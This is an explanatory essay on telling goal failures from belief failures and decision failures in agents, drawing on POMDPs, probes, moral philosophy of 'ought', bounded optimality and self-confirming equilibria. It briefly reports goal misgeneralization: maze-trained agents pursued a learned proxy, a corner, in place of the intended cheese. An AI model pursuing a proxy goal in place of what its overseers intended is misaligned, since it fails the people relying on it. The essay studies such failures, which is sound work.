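# Acting Optimally on One's Own Beliefs or on the True Environment: Telling Failures of Goals from Failures of Beliefs

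## Decision problems, beliefs and a wrong turn

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. An action is objectively optimal if it is the best one for a stated goal in the environment as it really is. It is subjectively optimal if it has the highest expected value for that goal under the agent's own beliefs. The two standards agree when the agent knows everything relevant to its choice, but an agent with false or incomplete beliefs can choose an action that is subjectively optimal and objectively poor. When an agent does something wrong, researchers who study AI systems use this distinction to find out whether the fault lay in its goal, in its beliefs, or in the step from goal and beliefs to action.

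### A courier at a junction

A courier robot with a parcel stands at a junction between an east door and a west door. Going through the addressee's door is worth 10 points, and going through the other is worth 0. The addressee is behind the east door, but the robot goes through the west one.

Perhaps the robot had a false belief. Suppose it gave probability 0.8 to the addressee being in the west. Under that belief, going west is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and going east is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so a robot that wants to deliver the parcel should go west. This is a belief failure, because the action was subjectively optimal for the intended goal but turned out badly because the belief was false.

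Alternatively, the robot may have been trying to reach a battery charger behind the west door. In this case, the goal it learned in training assigns a value of 10 to reaching the charger and 0 to delivery. The robot may well believe with probability 0.9 that the addressee is in the east, but that belief has no bearing on where the charger is. A bad action that serves some goal other than the intended one is a goal failure.

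In the remaining case, the robot gives probability 0.9 to "east", wants to deliver, and has no interest in the charger. Going east has an expected value of 9 for the robot and going west has 1, but it goes west. This is a decision failure, a bad action that the agent's own goal and beliefs did not favour.

| | Probability on "east" | Robot's own goal | West / east by its own goal and belief | West / east by the intended goal and its belief | West / east in the real building |
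|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief failure | 0.2 | deliver | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 0 / 10 |
| Goal failure | 0.9 | charge | 10 / 0 | 1 / 9 | 0 / 10 |
| Decision failure | 0.9 | deliver | 1 / 9 | 1 / 9 | 0 / 10 |

Regret is the value lost by taking one action instead of the best one, measured by a stated goal and a stated belief or environment. The regret is 10 in every row when measured by delivery in the real building, and someone watching the corridor would see the same wrong turn each time. An observer who knows the robot's belief can pick out the belief failure. To tell the goal failure from the decision failure, the observer also needs to know the robot's own goal, because both robots hold the same belief and have the same regret of 8 under that belief and the intended goal.

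Real failures can mix these causes. A robot with a mild preference for charging and a shaky belief about the addressee would fit no single row. Words such as "believes" and "wants" also need care. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides an agent's choice into a belief about the current state, a preference over outcomes and a mechanism that turns both into an action. The paper uses these terms as operational descriptions of what it measures, without claiming that the system has human-like cognition or experience. Likewise, the courier's "belief" is just a probability distribution that its choice is assumed to depend on.

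### Different faults, different repairs

According to Okcu and colleagues, the distinction matters in practice because the failures can look alike from outside but call for different interventions. A robot with a false belief needs better information, such as a newer map or a second look at the nameplate. A robot whose goal is to reach the charger needs that goal corrected. If the belief and goal are both sound, the link between them and the action needs repair.

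The wrong repair can fail to help or even make things worse. A better map only helps the charger-seeking robot find the charger. More evidence does not fix the decision failure either. If the robot's confidence in "east" rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and it still goes west, the loss by its own estimate grows from 8 points to 9.8.

The charger example has a close parallel in experiments with trained agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes agents that learned to run mazes where the cheese was always in the upper-right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agents navigated competently to the corner and ignored the cheese. This is usually called goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the training condition that permits it. In some mazes,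 every optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal, "go to the corner", is also optimal for the true goal, "go to the cheese", so these mazes never produce a training signal against the proxy. A courier that had only ever delivered to the west room, next to the charger, would have had the same flaw in its training, and correcting its goal would take practice runs in which the parcel and charger lie in different directions. The maze result doesn't settle whether the agents had the wrong goal or a false belief, since an agent that still wanted cheese and was convinced that cheese is always in the corner would have run the same route.

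Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide possible real examples of decision failures. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models, which are small by current standards, a game of choosing among buttons with unknown payoffs. The models' written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. Yet when the reasoning was correct, 64 percent of the actions were greedy, meaning the model pressed the best button it had tried so far and left others unexplored. Further reward-based training on the models' own reasoning narrowed this "knowing-doing gap".

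Extra reasoning before the action may have some of the same effect. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether a model correctly judges that a task needs an external tool with whether it then calls the tool. On tasks that all required one, a standard version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.58 percentage points. In the version that reasons first, the difference was only 1.96 points. Both results rest on the substantial assumption that what a model writes is evidence of what it knows, though the improvement at least shows that the fault was not simply a lack of information.

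### States, actions and policies

The courier makes a single choice. Most agents make many, and each choice changes what they can do next. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four components:

- S, a set of states. A state is a full description of everything relevant at one moment. For the courier it consists of the robot's position and the addressee's.
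- A, a set of actions, such as "go east" and "go west".
- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A robot with slipping wheels might have a 0.95 chance of moving where it meant to and a 0.05 chance of staying put.
- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. It is the goal in numerical form; decision theorists would usually speak of utility.

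"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Earlier history adds nothing.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it follows the policy. Over a long or endless run, later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. The value then satisfies

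V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent ends up.

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. Its value function V⋆ obeys the same equation with the best action in place of the policy's action:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V⋆(s′) ].

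One way to solve this is to work backwards. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted one-step value. The calculation continues, adding one step at a time, until the values converge. An optimal policy then picks an action that maximizes this sum in each state.

How bad a wrong turn is depends on whether it is measured by immediate reward or by value. In the original example, the choice of door ends the run, so going west loses all 10 points. If the robot instead turns round and γ is 0.95, it receives nothing for going west or walking back, then receives 10 at the east door two steps late. The wrong turn is then worth 0.95² × 10, or about 9.03. The regret falls from 10 to just under 1, although the immediate reward for going west is still 0. Judging an action suboptimal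 therefore requires an assumption about what the agent does afterwards.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In a Markov decision process, the agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows the present state. The courier doesn't always know its present state, because half of that state is the location of a person behind a closed door. Kaelbling and colleagues begin with a similar example, a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner or a T-junction as an L-junction. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles such cases by adding to the Markov decision process a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

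An agent in a POMDP needs memory, and the belief state is a compact form of it. A belief state b assigns a probability to every state of the world. After an action a and an observation o, the agent replaces b with

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over the old states s and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, describes this as prediction followed by correction: the agent first works out where its action has probably taken it, then reweights the possibilities by how well each fits the observation.

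The courier's false belief can arise in this way. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each door and reads the notice at the junction with a camera that misreads one time in five. The notice correctly says "east", but the camera returns "west". The weight on west becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the weight on east 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The courier calculated correctly and did not overestimate the camera's reliability, so its false belief was a result of bad luck.

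If the agent updates correctly, its belief state holds everything in its history that could help it choose. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions, and the agent can plan over belief states. The most probable state alone is not enough, as Kaelbling and colleagues show with an example involving two doors. Opening one door reveals a tiger and gives a reward of −100, while opening the other gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. With one move left and no idea where the tiger is, opening a door has an expected value of −45, so listening is better. At a confidence of 0.8, the same as the courier's, opening the likelier door is still worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The agent should open a door only when its confidence reaches 0.9. The courier is right to act at 0.8 because choosing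 the wrong door carries no penalty. Someone who knew only each agent's best guess would wrongly judge the listening agent to be too hesitant.

In the POMDP framework, the agent's reward for an action is an average over its belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the agent cannot gain reward merely by believing it is in good states, because the designer has built the belief update from a correct model of transitions and observations, so the probabilities in the belief are the true ones given the agent's history. Without a correct model, this guarantee no longer holds. If the courier's camera is wrong four times in five, but the robot trusts it to be right four times in five, three readings of "west" in a row will raise its confidence in the wrong door to about 0.98.

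### Activations and probes

Nobody builds a belief state into a language model, so researchers who want to know its beliefs must ask it or look for traces of them inside it. A neural network's activations are the numbers its layers compute in turning a particular input into an output. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some fact about the environment from those numbers. For the courier, researchers would record activations over many runs, pair each record with the addressee's actual location, and fit a probe that gives a probability for each door on a new run.

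Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to reconstruct a language model's picture of a grid world and compared its moves with those that would be best if that picture were accurate. Probe results are weaker evidence than the word "belief" suggests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of such methods, that an accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it. A probe could read "east" from the courier's activations with near-perfect accuracy while another part of the network, with no access to that information, turned the wheels west.

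## Judging an action by the facts, by the evidence or by the agent's beliefs

We can judge an action by the facts or by the agent's beliefs. Philosophers who study moral obligation often use a third standard, the evidence, meaning the probabilities the agent would hold if it drew the right conclusions from what it had observed. The courier that misread a notice by bad luck believed what its evidence supported, so its evidence and its belief favoured the same door. If an agent reasons badly, its evidence can favour one door while its beliefs favour the other.

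### Three standards

Let U(a, s) be the value of taking action a in state s. If the decision has many steps, this value includes later rewards, as in the equation for V⋆. Let s⋆ be the true state. Let p(s | e) be the probability that the agent's evidence e warrants for state s, and b(s) the probability that the agent actually assigns to s.

- An action is objectively optimal if it maximizes U(a, s⋆).
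- An action is optimal on the evidence if it maximizes Σ p(s | e) · U(a, s).
- An action is subjectively optimal if it maximizes Σ b(s) · U(a, s).

The sums run over all possible states. To cover mistakes about how the environment works, s can stand for a full hypothesis about the environment, including its transition probabilities. An agent with false beliefs about how the environment works then plans with the wrong transition probabilities, while the objective standard uses the true ones.

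Philosophers often use "objective" more strictly, judging an action by what will actually happen. In *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, Muñoz and Spencer hold that a gambler objectively ought to play a slot machine that will in fact pay out, even if the odds are poor. The same gambler should keep the money if the choice is judged by the true transition probabilities, as in the formulas above. An agent that plans perfectly with the true dynamics will therefore still lose some of its bets.

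Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* describes a case in which the right choice is different under each standard. Jill, a doctor, must choose among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug X would in fact be best, Jill believes Y would be, and her evidence supports Z. Suppose that exactly one drug works, and that the working drug is worth 10 and the others 0. The evidence supports probabilities of 0.1 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.7 for Z, but Jill has misread it and assigns them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

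| Drug | Value by the facts | Expected value on the evidence | Expected value on Jill's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | **10** | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | **8** |
| Z | 0 | **7** | 1 |

Prescribing Y is subjectively optimal for Jill, although it looks like a poor choice on the evidence and does nothing for the patient. A doctor who read the evidence correctly would prescribe Z, which is also useless. If Jill meant to pick up Y but took X by mistake, the patient would recover, and anyone who judged her by results would miss her mistake.

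### Cases where the sensible choice is never the best one

A case that Frank Jackson published in 1991 shows why it is a mistake to treat the objective standard as the real target and the other two as approximations to it. Smith (2022) sets out the case in *Moral Decision Guides*, with values taken from Zimmerman. In this case, Jill knows that drug B will partly cure her patient. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him. Her evidence gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, but A is in fact the cure.

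| Option | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should give B. Yet she knows before choosing that B is not objectively best, because one of A and C is worth 10 points more. To have any chance of doing what is objectively best, she would have to accept a 50% chance of killing the patient.

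She also should not pick a drug just because it is most likely to be best, just as the listener in Kaelbling and colleagues' tiger problem should not open the likelier door at a probability of 0.8. Even if her evidence raised the probability that A is best to 0.9, A's expected value would be 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, still below 40. She should switch to A only above a probability of about 0.93. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, make the same point with a driver at a blind country crossroads. The road is very probably clear, so speeding through is very probably the best option, but the driver should still slow down. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, speeding through might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes.

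Kolodny and MacFarlane's main example is a flooded mine, which they credit to Derek Parfit and, before him, Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, but blocking the other drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns. The miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one saves 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, while blocking neither saves 9. Parfit (1988) discusses an early version of the case in *What We Together Do* and concludes that the right decision is certain to be objectively wrong.

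Scoring agents by how often they take the objectively optimal action can therefore rank a worse agent above a better one. Over 100 such floods, an agent that always leaves both shafts open saves 900 of the 1,000 miners and scores zero, while an agent that flips a coin to choose which shaft to block saves about 500 and scores about 50 percent. Average regret by the facts would rank the two correctly, since the first agent loses one miner per flood and the second loses five on average. On a single flood, though, an agent that happens to block the right shaft has zero regret.

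Giving an action partial credit for resembling the best one doesn't help either. Muñoz and Spencer use a version with 100 miners, in which blocking neither shaft saves 90 for certain. The rescuer knows that the best action, given the facts, is to block one of the shafts, but not which one. An agent that blocked a shaft to resemble the best action would give up 90 certain survivors for an even chance of saving 100 or none.

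The objective standard also counts against gathering information. In the tiger problem, an agent that knew where the tiger was would open the other door at once. Listening is therefore never objectively optimal, although it is the right first move for an agent that has no idea where the tiger is.

### What philosophers mean by "ought"

Philosophers have mostly treated these standards as rival accounts of what a person morally ought to do. Objectivists hold that the facts determine this. Critics complain that this view condemns decent people, and objectivists reply that a person can act wrongly without deserving blame. Graham illustrates this in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* with Chen, who can flip a light switch to help someone find a wallet but has no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. An objectivist can say that flipping the switch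 is wrong but blameless, like mistakenly taking a stranger's identical jacket. Chen might even deserve blame for refusing to help.

Jackson's case is harder for objectivists, because Jill knows that B is wrong by their standard and should give it anyway. Zimmerman argues that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Since a conscientious Jill would give B, he concludes that giving B cannot be wrong. A review of Zimmerman's *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests how an objectivist could reject his premise about conscientious people. They normally avoid known wrongs because they can usually identify a permissible option. Jill can't, so she may choose a small wrong to avoid risking a much greater one.

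Graham gave a similar explanation in 2010, adding that the "ought" in "Jill ought to give B" is a practical one about means and goals. Smith objects that Jill morally ought to give B even if she has no interest in acting morally, so this "ought" cannot depend on her goals.

Another complaint against objectivism is that nobody can use it without knowing the facts. Graham answers by combining an objective theory with decision theory. A selfish person who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure can use that theory to value each possible outcome, then weight those values by the outcomes' probabilities. The theory of well-being need not mention probability. In the formulas above, U comes from the objective theory and the probabilities come from the agent. Smith's own theory has a similar structure, with a principle of objective rightness at the top and decision guides below it for people who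 are uncertain.

Defenders of the evidence standard hold that what people ought to do depends on their uncertainty. Zimmerman holds roughly that people ought to choose the best bet on their evidence, which is often the option with the highest expected value. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, reaches the same verdict about Jill by appealing to reasons instead of expected value. The fact that A is the cure would be a strong reason to give A, but Jill has no access to that fact, so it has no bearing on what she ought to do. She does know that A carries a 50 percent risk of death, which is a reason against giving it. Kiesewetter prefers to talk of reasons because some moral theories do not rank options by degree. A Kantian who asks whether everyone could act on the same rule, for example, gets only a yes or a no, and so cannot rate an option as slightly worse than the best.

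Advice is a problem for both the evidence standard and the belief standard. Suppose the rescuers decide that they ought to leave both shafts open, and someone who knows where the miners are says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." As Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, the adviser appears to disagree with the rescuers, and to be right. If "ought" referred only to the rescuers' information, the adviser would be mistaken. Kiesewetter accepts that obligations can depend on information a person does not yet have, and thinks defenders of the evidence standard can account for this by choosing the right body of evidence.

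Kolodny and MacFarlane don't think the rescuers and the adviser are using "ought" in two senses, because the two parties would then be talking past each other. Two senses would also be too few to cover another adviser they describe, who doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. This adviser can see that blocking shaft A guarantees nine survivors, while either alternative risks all ten lives. Blocking shaft A is then excellent advice, although it is not the best option given the full facts or given what the rescuers know. Anyone who calls an action optimal therefore has to specify whose information they are using.

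The best-known defenders of a belief-based view are H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, who switched to it in the 1930s under Prichard's influence. Ross argued that people can always know whether they are doing what they believe to be best, but not whether they are doing what is best. He also suggested that people deserve blame exactly when they fail to do what they believe to be best. Zimmerman finds neither argument convincing. The first depends on the much-disputed assumption that people can always know what their obligations are, and the second doesn't allow for excuses.

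As Zimmerman formulates this view, people ought to do whatever they believe to be the best option. This differs from subjective optimality. In Jackson's case, Jill knows that B is not the best option, so a belief standard recommends B only if it weighs the possible outcomes by the agent's own probabilities, as the formula with b(s) does.

*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out the several senses of "wrong" that Parfit eventually chose to keep. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs were true. The evidence-relative sense replaces those beliefs with the ones the evidence gives the agent decisive reason to hold. *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*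 (Kiesewetter, 2012) discusses Parfit's example of a person facing a poisonous snake. The person believes that only running away will save them, when in fact only standing still will. They ought to run relative to their belief, but to stand still relative to the facts.

Kiesewetter points out that the mine case is a counterexample to these definitions. The rescuers believe that the miners are in one of the shafts and that the chances are even, and both beliefs are true. Supposing them to be true therefore changes nothing, so the definitions give the same answer as the facts, which is that the rescuers should block a shaft. A researcher who reads an agent's beliefs and asks what would be best "if they were true" can make the same mistake. For an uncertain agent, the calculation has to use the whole probability distribution.

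Zimmerman objects to multiplying senses of "ought" because it leaves Jill without an answer. If an adviser tells her that she objectively ought to give one drug and subjectively ought to give another, she will ask which "ought" she should act on. This objection is fair for someone who has to choose, but a researcher examining the choice afterwards can use all the standards together. The facts determine how much harm the action did, the evidence shows whether the agent should have known better, and the agent's belief shows whether the action made sense from its point of view.

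### Absurd beliefs

The belief standard may excuse too much. If Jill became convinced, for no reason, that drug C was a harmless cure, giving C would be subjectively optimal. Parfit avoided this result in 1988 by defining subjective rightness in terms of what a person has reason to believe, because he held that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act.

The alternative is to judge the choice by the agent's beliefs and assess those beliefs separately. In the case of drugs X, Y and Z, Jill prescribes Y. Her regret under her own belief is zero, so her choice follows correctly from her belief. Her regret on the evidence is 7 − 2 = 5, all of it because she misread the evidence. A second doctor reads the evidence correctly, gives Z a probability of 0.7, and prescribes Y anyway. This doctor's regret is 5 both on the evidence and under their own belief. The evidence standard alone cannot distinguish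 the two doctors, although Jill needs to learn to interpret test results and the second doctor needs to act on them.

For diagnosis, this is a good answer to the objection, though Jill may still be to blame for believing something absurd. The answer also assumes that the belief arose independently of the goal. If an agent believes whatever suits its aims, a goal failure can look like an honest mistake.

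Absurd beliefs about value need different treatment. The Notre Dame review gives the example of Achilles, who believes that martial glory is the highest good and is considering whether to drag Hector's body around the walls of Troy. If Achilles' own values determined U, the act could be the best available. Judging subjective optimality by the intended goal instead makes the act a goal failure, however sincere his belief.

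Goal failures are harder to tell from belief failures when an agent is unsure what is valuable. In another case from the review, Jill can cure her patient completely with either of two drugs. Making one means killing a dog, and making the other means wiping out a species of lichen. A trusted guru tells her that one of these would sacrifice something of immense importance but won't say which. Jill should settle for the partial cure, as she did when she was uncertain about the drugs themselves. An AI agent that is unsure what its user wants faces the same kind of uncertainty. A wrong guess about the user's wishes is a belief failure if the states in the model include those wishes, but it will look like a goal failure if the states leave them out and U has the correct wishes built in.

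### What counts as optimal for a limited machine

An agent can have true beliefs and the right goal and still be unable to work out what to do. Judging acts by their expected value instead of their actual value does not remove this difficulty. Fred Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility for help. Smith notes that relatively few people can estimate which act would maximize expected value.

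*The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) describes a case that is especially hard for the evidence standard. Harry has three ways to treat a patient. Each might work, but with the first the patient could lose a foot, with the second the left hand, and with the third the right hand. Losing the foot would be the least bad outcome and losing the right hand the worst. Harry could work out the exact probabilities of these outcomes from his evidence, but he has no time. A reliable colleague assures him that, given those probabilities, the treatment that risks the foot is not the best. According to the Notre Dame review, Zimmerman concedes that a conscientious Harry would choose that treatment anyway, and now bases obligations only on the probabilities that a person has actually and justifiably formed. The reviewer finds this odd, because thinking harder would then change people's obligations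 instead of revealing them.

In planning problems, an agent can have all the information it needs to find the best plan and still be unable to find it in time. A van driver with a perfect map and 20 addresses to visit can take them in 20! different orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A program that compared a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to check them all. A program that built up the best route from the best routes through smaller groups of addresses would need roughly 400 million steps, which would take less than a second at the same speed. Both programs have the same true beliefs and the same goal, but only the second can find the best route in time to use it.

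Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by applying the word "optimal" to programs instead of actions. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run in the same kind of environment. In symbols, the best program is

l⋆ = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the class of environments, and V is the expected utility of running program l on that machine in those environments. Perfect rationality, by contrast, would require the agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, as though calculation took no time. No physical machine can do that.

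Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines working under time pressure, and illustrated this with a model of an automated mail sorter. They also defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program for the original machine on sufficiently hard problems.

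A bounded-optimal agent can take actions that are not subjectively optimal. Suppose an agent loses half a point for every second it spends thinking. A quick rule finds a route worth 8 after one second, for a net value of 7.5. A full search finds a route worth 10 after ten seconds, for a net 5. The agent should use the quick rule, although the route it finds is 2 points worse than the best one on its own accurate map. This is a decision failure by the definitions so far, but the way the agent chooses actions from its beliefs doesn't need fixing. It would do better only with more time or a faster machine.

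Bounded optimality can also excuse almost any action if the limit on computation is tight enough, because the best program available under that limit could produce it. Researchers can't directly check whether a language model is bounded optimal, since nobody can search through all the programs that a large neural network could implement. But they can change the limit and see whether the model's mistakes change. The gap between judgement and action is much smaller in the Qwen3 version that reasons first, so a shortage of computation is a plausible explanation for the standard version's mistakes. A shortage of computation is a much less likely explanation if an agent keeps making the same mistake however long it has to think.

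## Acting well on a wrong belief over many steps

An agent that makes many choices can act to gain information as well as reward, so a detour that looks misdirected may be the best way to resolve its uncertainty. Its choices also determine which evidence it sees, and a false belief may last indefinitely because the agent never takes the action that would correct it.

### Planning over beliefs

Karl Johan Åström described the general framework for POMDPs in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra later adapted it for AI. For an agent that plans over its belief states, the value of a belief b satisfies the Bellman equation

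V⋆(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(o | a, b) · V⋆(b′) ],

where the first sum runs over states and the second over observations.

- Σ b(s) · R(s, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a, averaged over the states it considers possible.
- Pr(o | a, b) is the probability of observing o after action a, according to the agent's own belief and model. It equals Σ O(s′, a, o) · T(s, a, s′) · b(s), summed over both s and s′.
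- V⋆(b′) is the value of continuing optimally from the updated belief b′.

This equation has the same form as the one for V⋆(s), with beliefs in place of states. Observations add value only through b′, and only if some possible observation would change what the agent does later.

### A detour to the notice board

Suppose the courier can read a notice board before choosing a door. The board always shows the right door, and reading it deducts 1 point. Without discounting, reading the board and then going to the right door earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, whatever the courier believed beforehand.

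| Probability on "west" | Go west now | Go east now | Read the board first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | **9** |
| 0.95 | **9.5** | 0.5 | 9 |

The courier should read the board if its confidence is below 0.9 and go straight to a door if it is higher. In the original example, the addressee is behind the east door. The courier with a belief of 0.8 reads the board, goes east and earns 9 points. The more confident courier goes west and gets nothing. Both chose optimally given their beliefs, but their regrets in the real building are 1 and 10.

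If an observer knows only that the courier wants to deliver the parcel and that it thinks the addressee is in the west, the observer would expect it to go west and might take its trip to the board as a sign of some other goal. Reading the board would waste a point if the courier were certain that the addressee was in the west, but it isn't certain.

The verdict also depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how much it discounts later rewards. With one step left, reading the board is worth −1 and going west is worth 8, so reading has a regret of 9. With two steps left and no discounting, reading is the best choice. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, reading is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, the same as going west. An examiner who assumes the wrong horizon or discount factor can therefore judge a sound plan to be mistaken.

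### Beliefs about the present and about how things work

The courier's belief about the addressee concerns the current state. Its plan also depends on beliefs about how the environment works, such as how reliable the board is.

A second courier also gives "west" a probability of 0.8 but thinks the board is wrong one time in five. If the board showed "west", the courier's confidence in west would rise to about 0.94. If it showed "east", that confidence would fall to 0.5, and the two directions would be equally good. Since neither message could make east the better choice, the board is useless to this courier, and it goes straight west. A researcher who knew only the courier's belief about the addressee, and that the board is reliable, would think that, by the courier's own estimate, skipping the board had lowered its expected score by a point. The researcher would then wrongly diagnose a decision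 failure.

A false belief about the addressee's location ends when the courier opens the door, but one about how actions or sensors work can distort every later prediction and update. If the states include hypotheses about how the environment works, the agent can use the same Bellman equation to determine when an experiment is worthwhile. But experiments only lead to the truth if the agent's set of hypotheses contains it. If it doesn't, the agent has a misspecified model. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes misspecification from ambiguity, in which a decision maker doesn't know which model in a set is correct but trusts that one of them is.

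### An option the agent never tries

A wrong belief can survive even if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose a courier delivers to the third floor every day. Taking the stairs is worth 6 points. Taking the lift is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it is permanently broken. The lift works, but the courier gives this a probability of 0.1. The courier therefore expects the lift to be worth 1 point today and takes the stairs. The courier learns nothing about the lift by climbing the stairs, so it has the same belief the next day and makes the same choice.

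One ride would show whether the lift works, so a courier that plans ahead has a reason to try it. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the stairs forever is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. Trying the lift once and then using the better option is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 54 = 58.6. The courier therefore never tries the lift, and its policy loses 4 points a day even though it is optimal given the courier's belief. With a discount factor of 0.95, the stairs are worth 120 and trying the lift is worth 122.6, so a more patient courier tries the lift on the first day. If the patient courier gave a working lift a probability of only 0.01, it would also keep taking the stairs.

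Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. Beliefs about what would happen off that path can be false, because the players never observe anything that contradicts them. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. Formenti also credits Pierpaolo Battigalli, who independently introduced the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium".

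The courier's case is a one-player version of this, with the building in place of the opponents. With better feedback, such as seeing colleagues step out of the lift upstairs, the courier could learn that the lift works without having to ride it. Formenti proves more generally that, for players who distrust their own models, more informative feedback shrinks the set of behaviours that can persist.

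### Priors that prevent exploration

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that even an extremely open-minded agent can get stuck, so the problem in the lift example isn't limited to narrow-minded or impatient agents. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment and always maximizes its expected discounted reward. No computer could fully implement it.

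For any computable policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent disobeys. As long as AIXI obeys, this environment and the ordinary mixture of environments predict the same observations, so experience can't shift weight from one to the other.

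Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the punishing environment has probability 1/(1 + ε) for a chosen threshold ε. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value under the ordinary mixture stays above ε. If ε is 0.1, AIXI assigns a probability of about 0.91 to losing all future reward after a single departure.

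Such a prior can make AIXI predict only a third of a sequence of binary digits correctly, when random guessing would get half right. It can also keep AIXI pulling one lever forever when another gives more reward, provided the lever it pulls has a nonzero expected reward. AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own policy accurately, just as the courier is right about the stairs.

These results apply to Bayesian agents generally. Leike and Hutter note an exception when the agent's effective planning horizon grows without limit and the environment is an ergodic Markov decision process, in which the agent can always recover from a mistake.

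Extra exploration can help an agent correct a wrong belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on multi-agent learning, mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as though it were true. The courier would then try the lift about one day in ten until it learned the truth. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, its first ride would mean choosing a plan it values at 58.6 over one it values at 60. A strict test of subjective optimality would count this useful experiment as a decision failure. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp, an agent designed to explore enough to overcome its prior, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

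### Fitting the least-wrong model

One ride would correct the courier's belief about the lift. An agent with a misspecified model can try every option repeatedly and still be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such learning can end. For a single agent, let Q(y | x) be the true probability of consequence y after action x. The agent considers a set of alternatives Qθ(y | x), one for each value of a parameter θ, and takes action x with probability σ(x). Its policy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it passes two steps:

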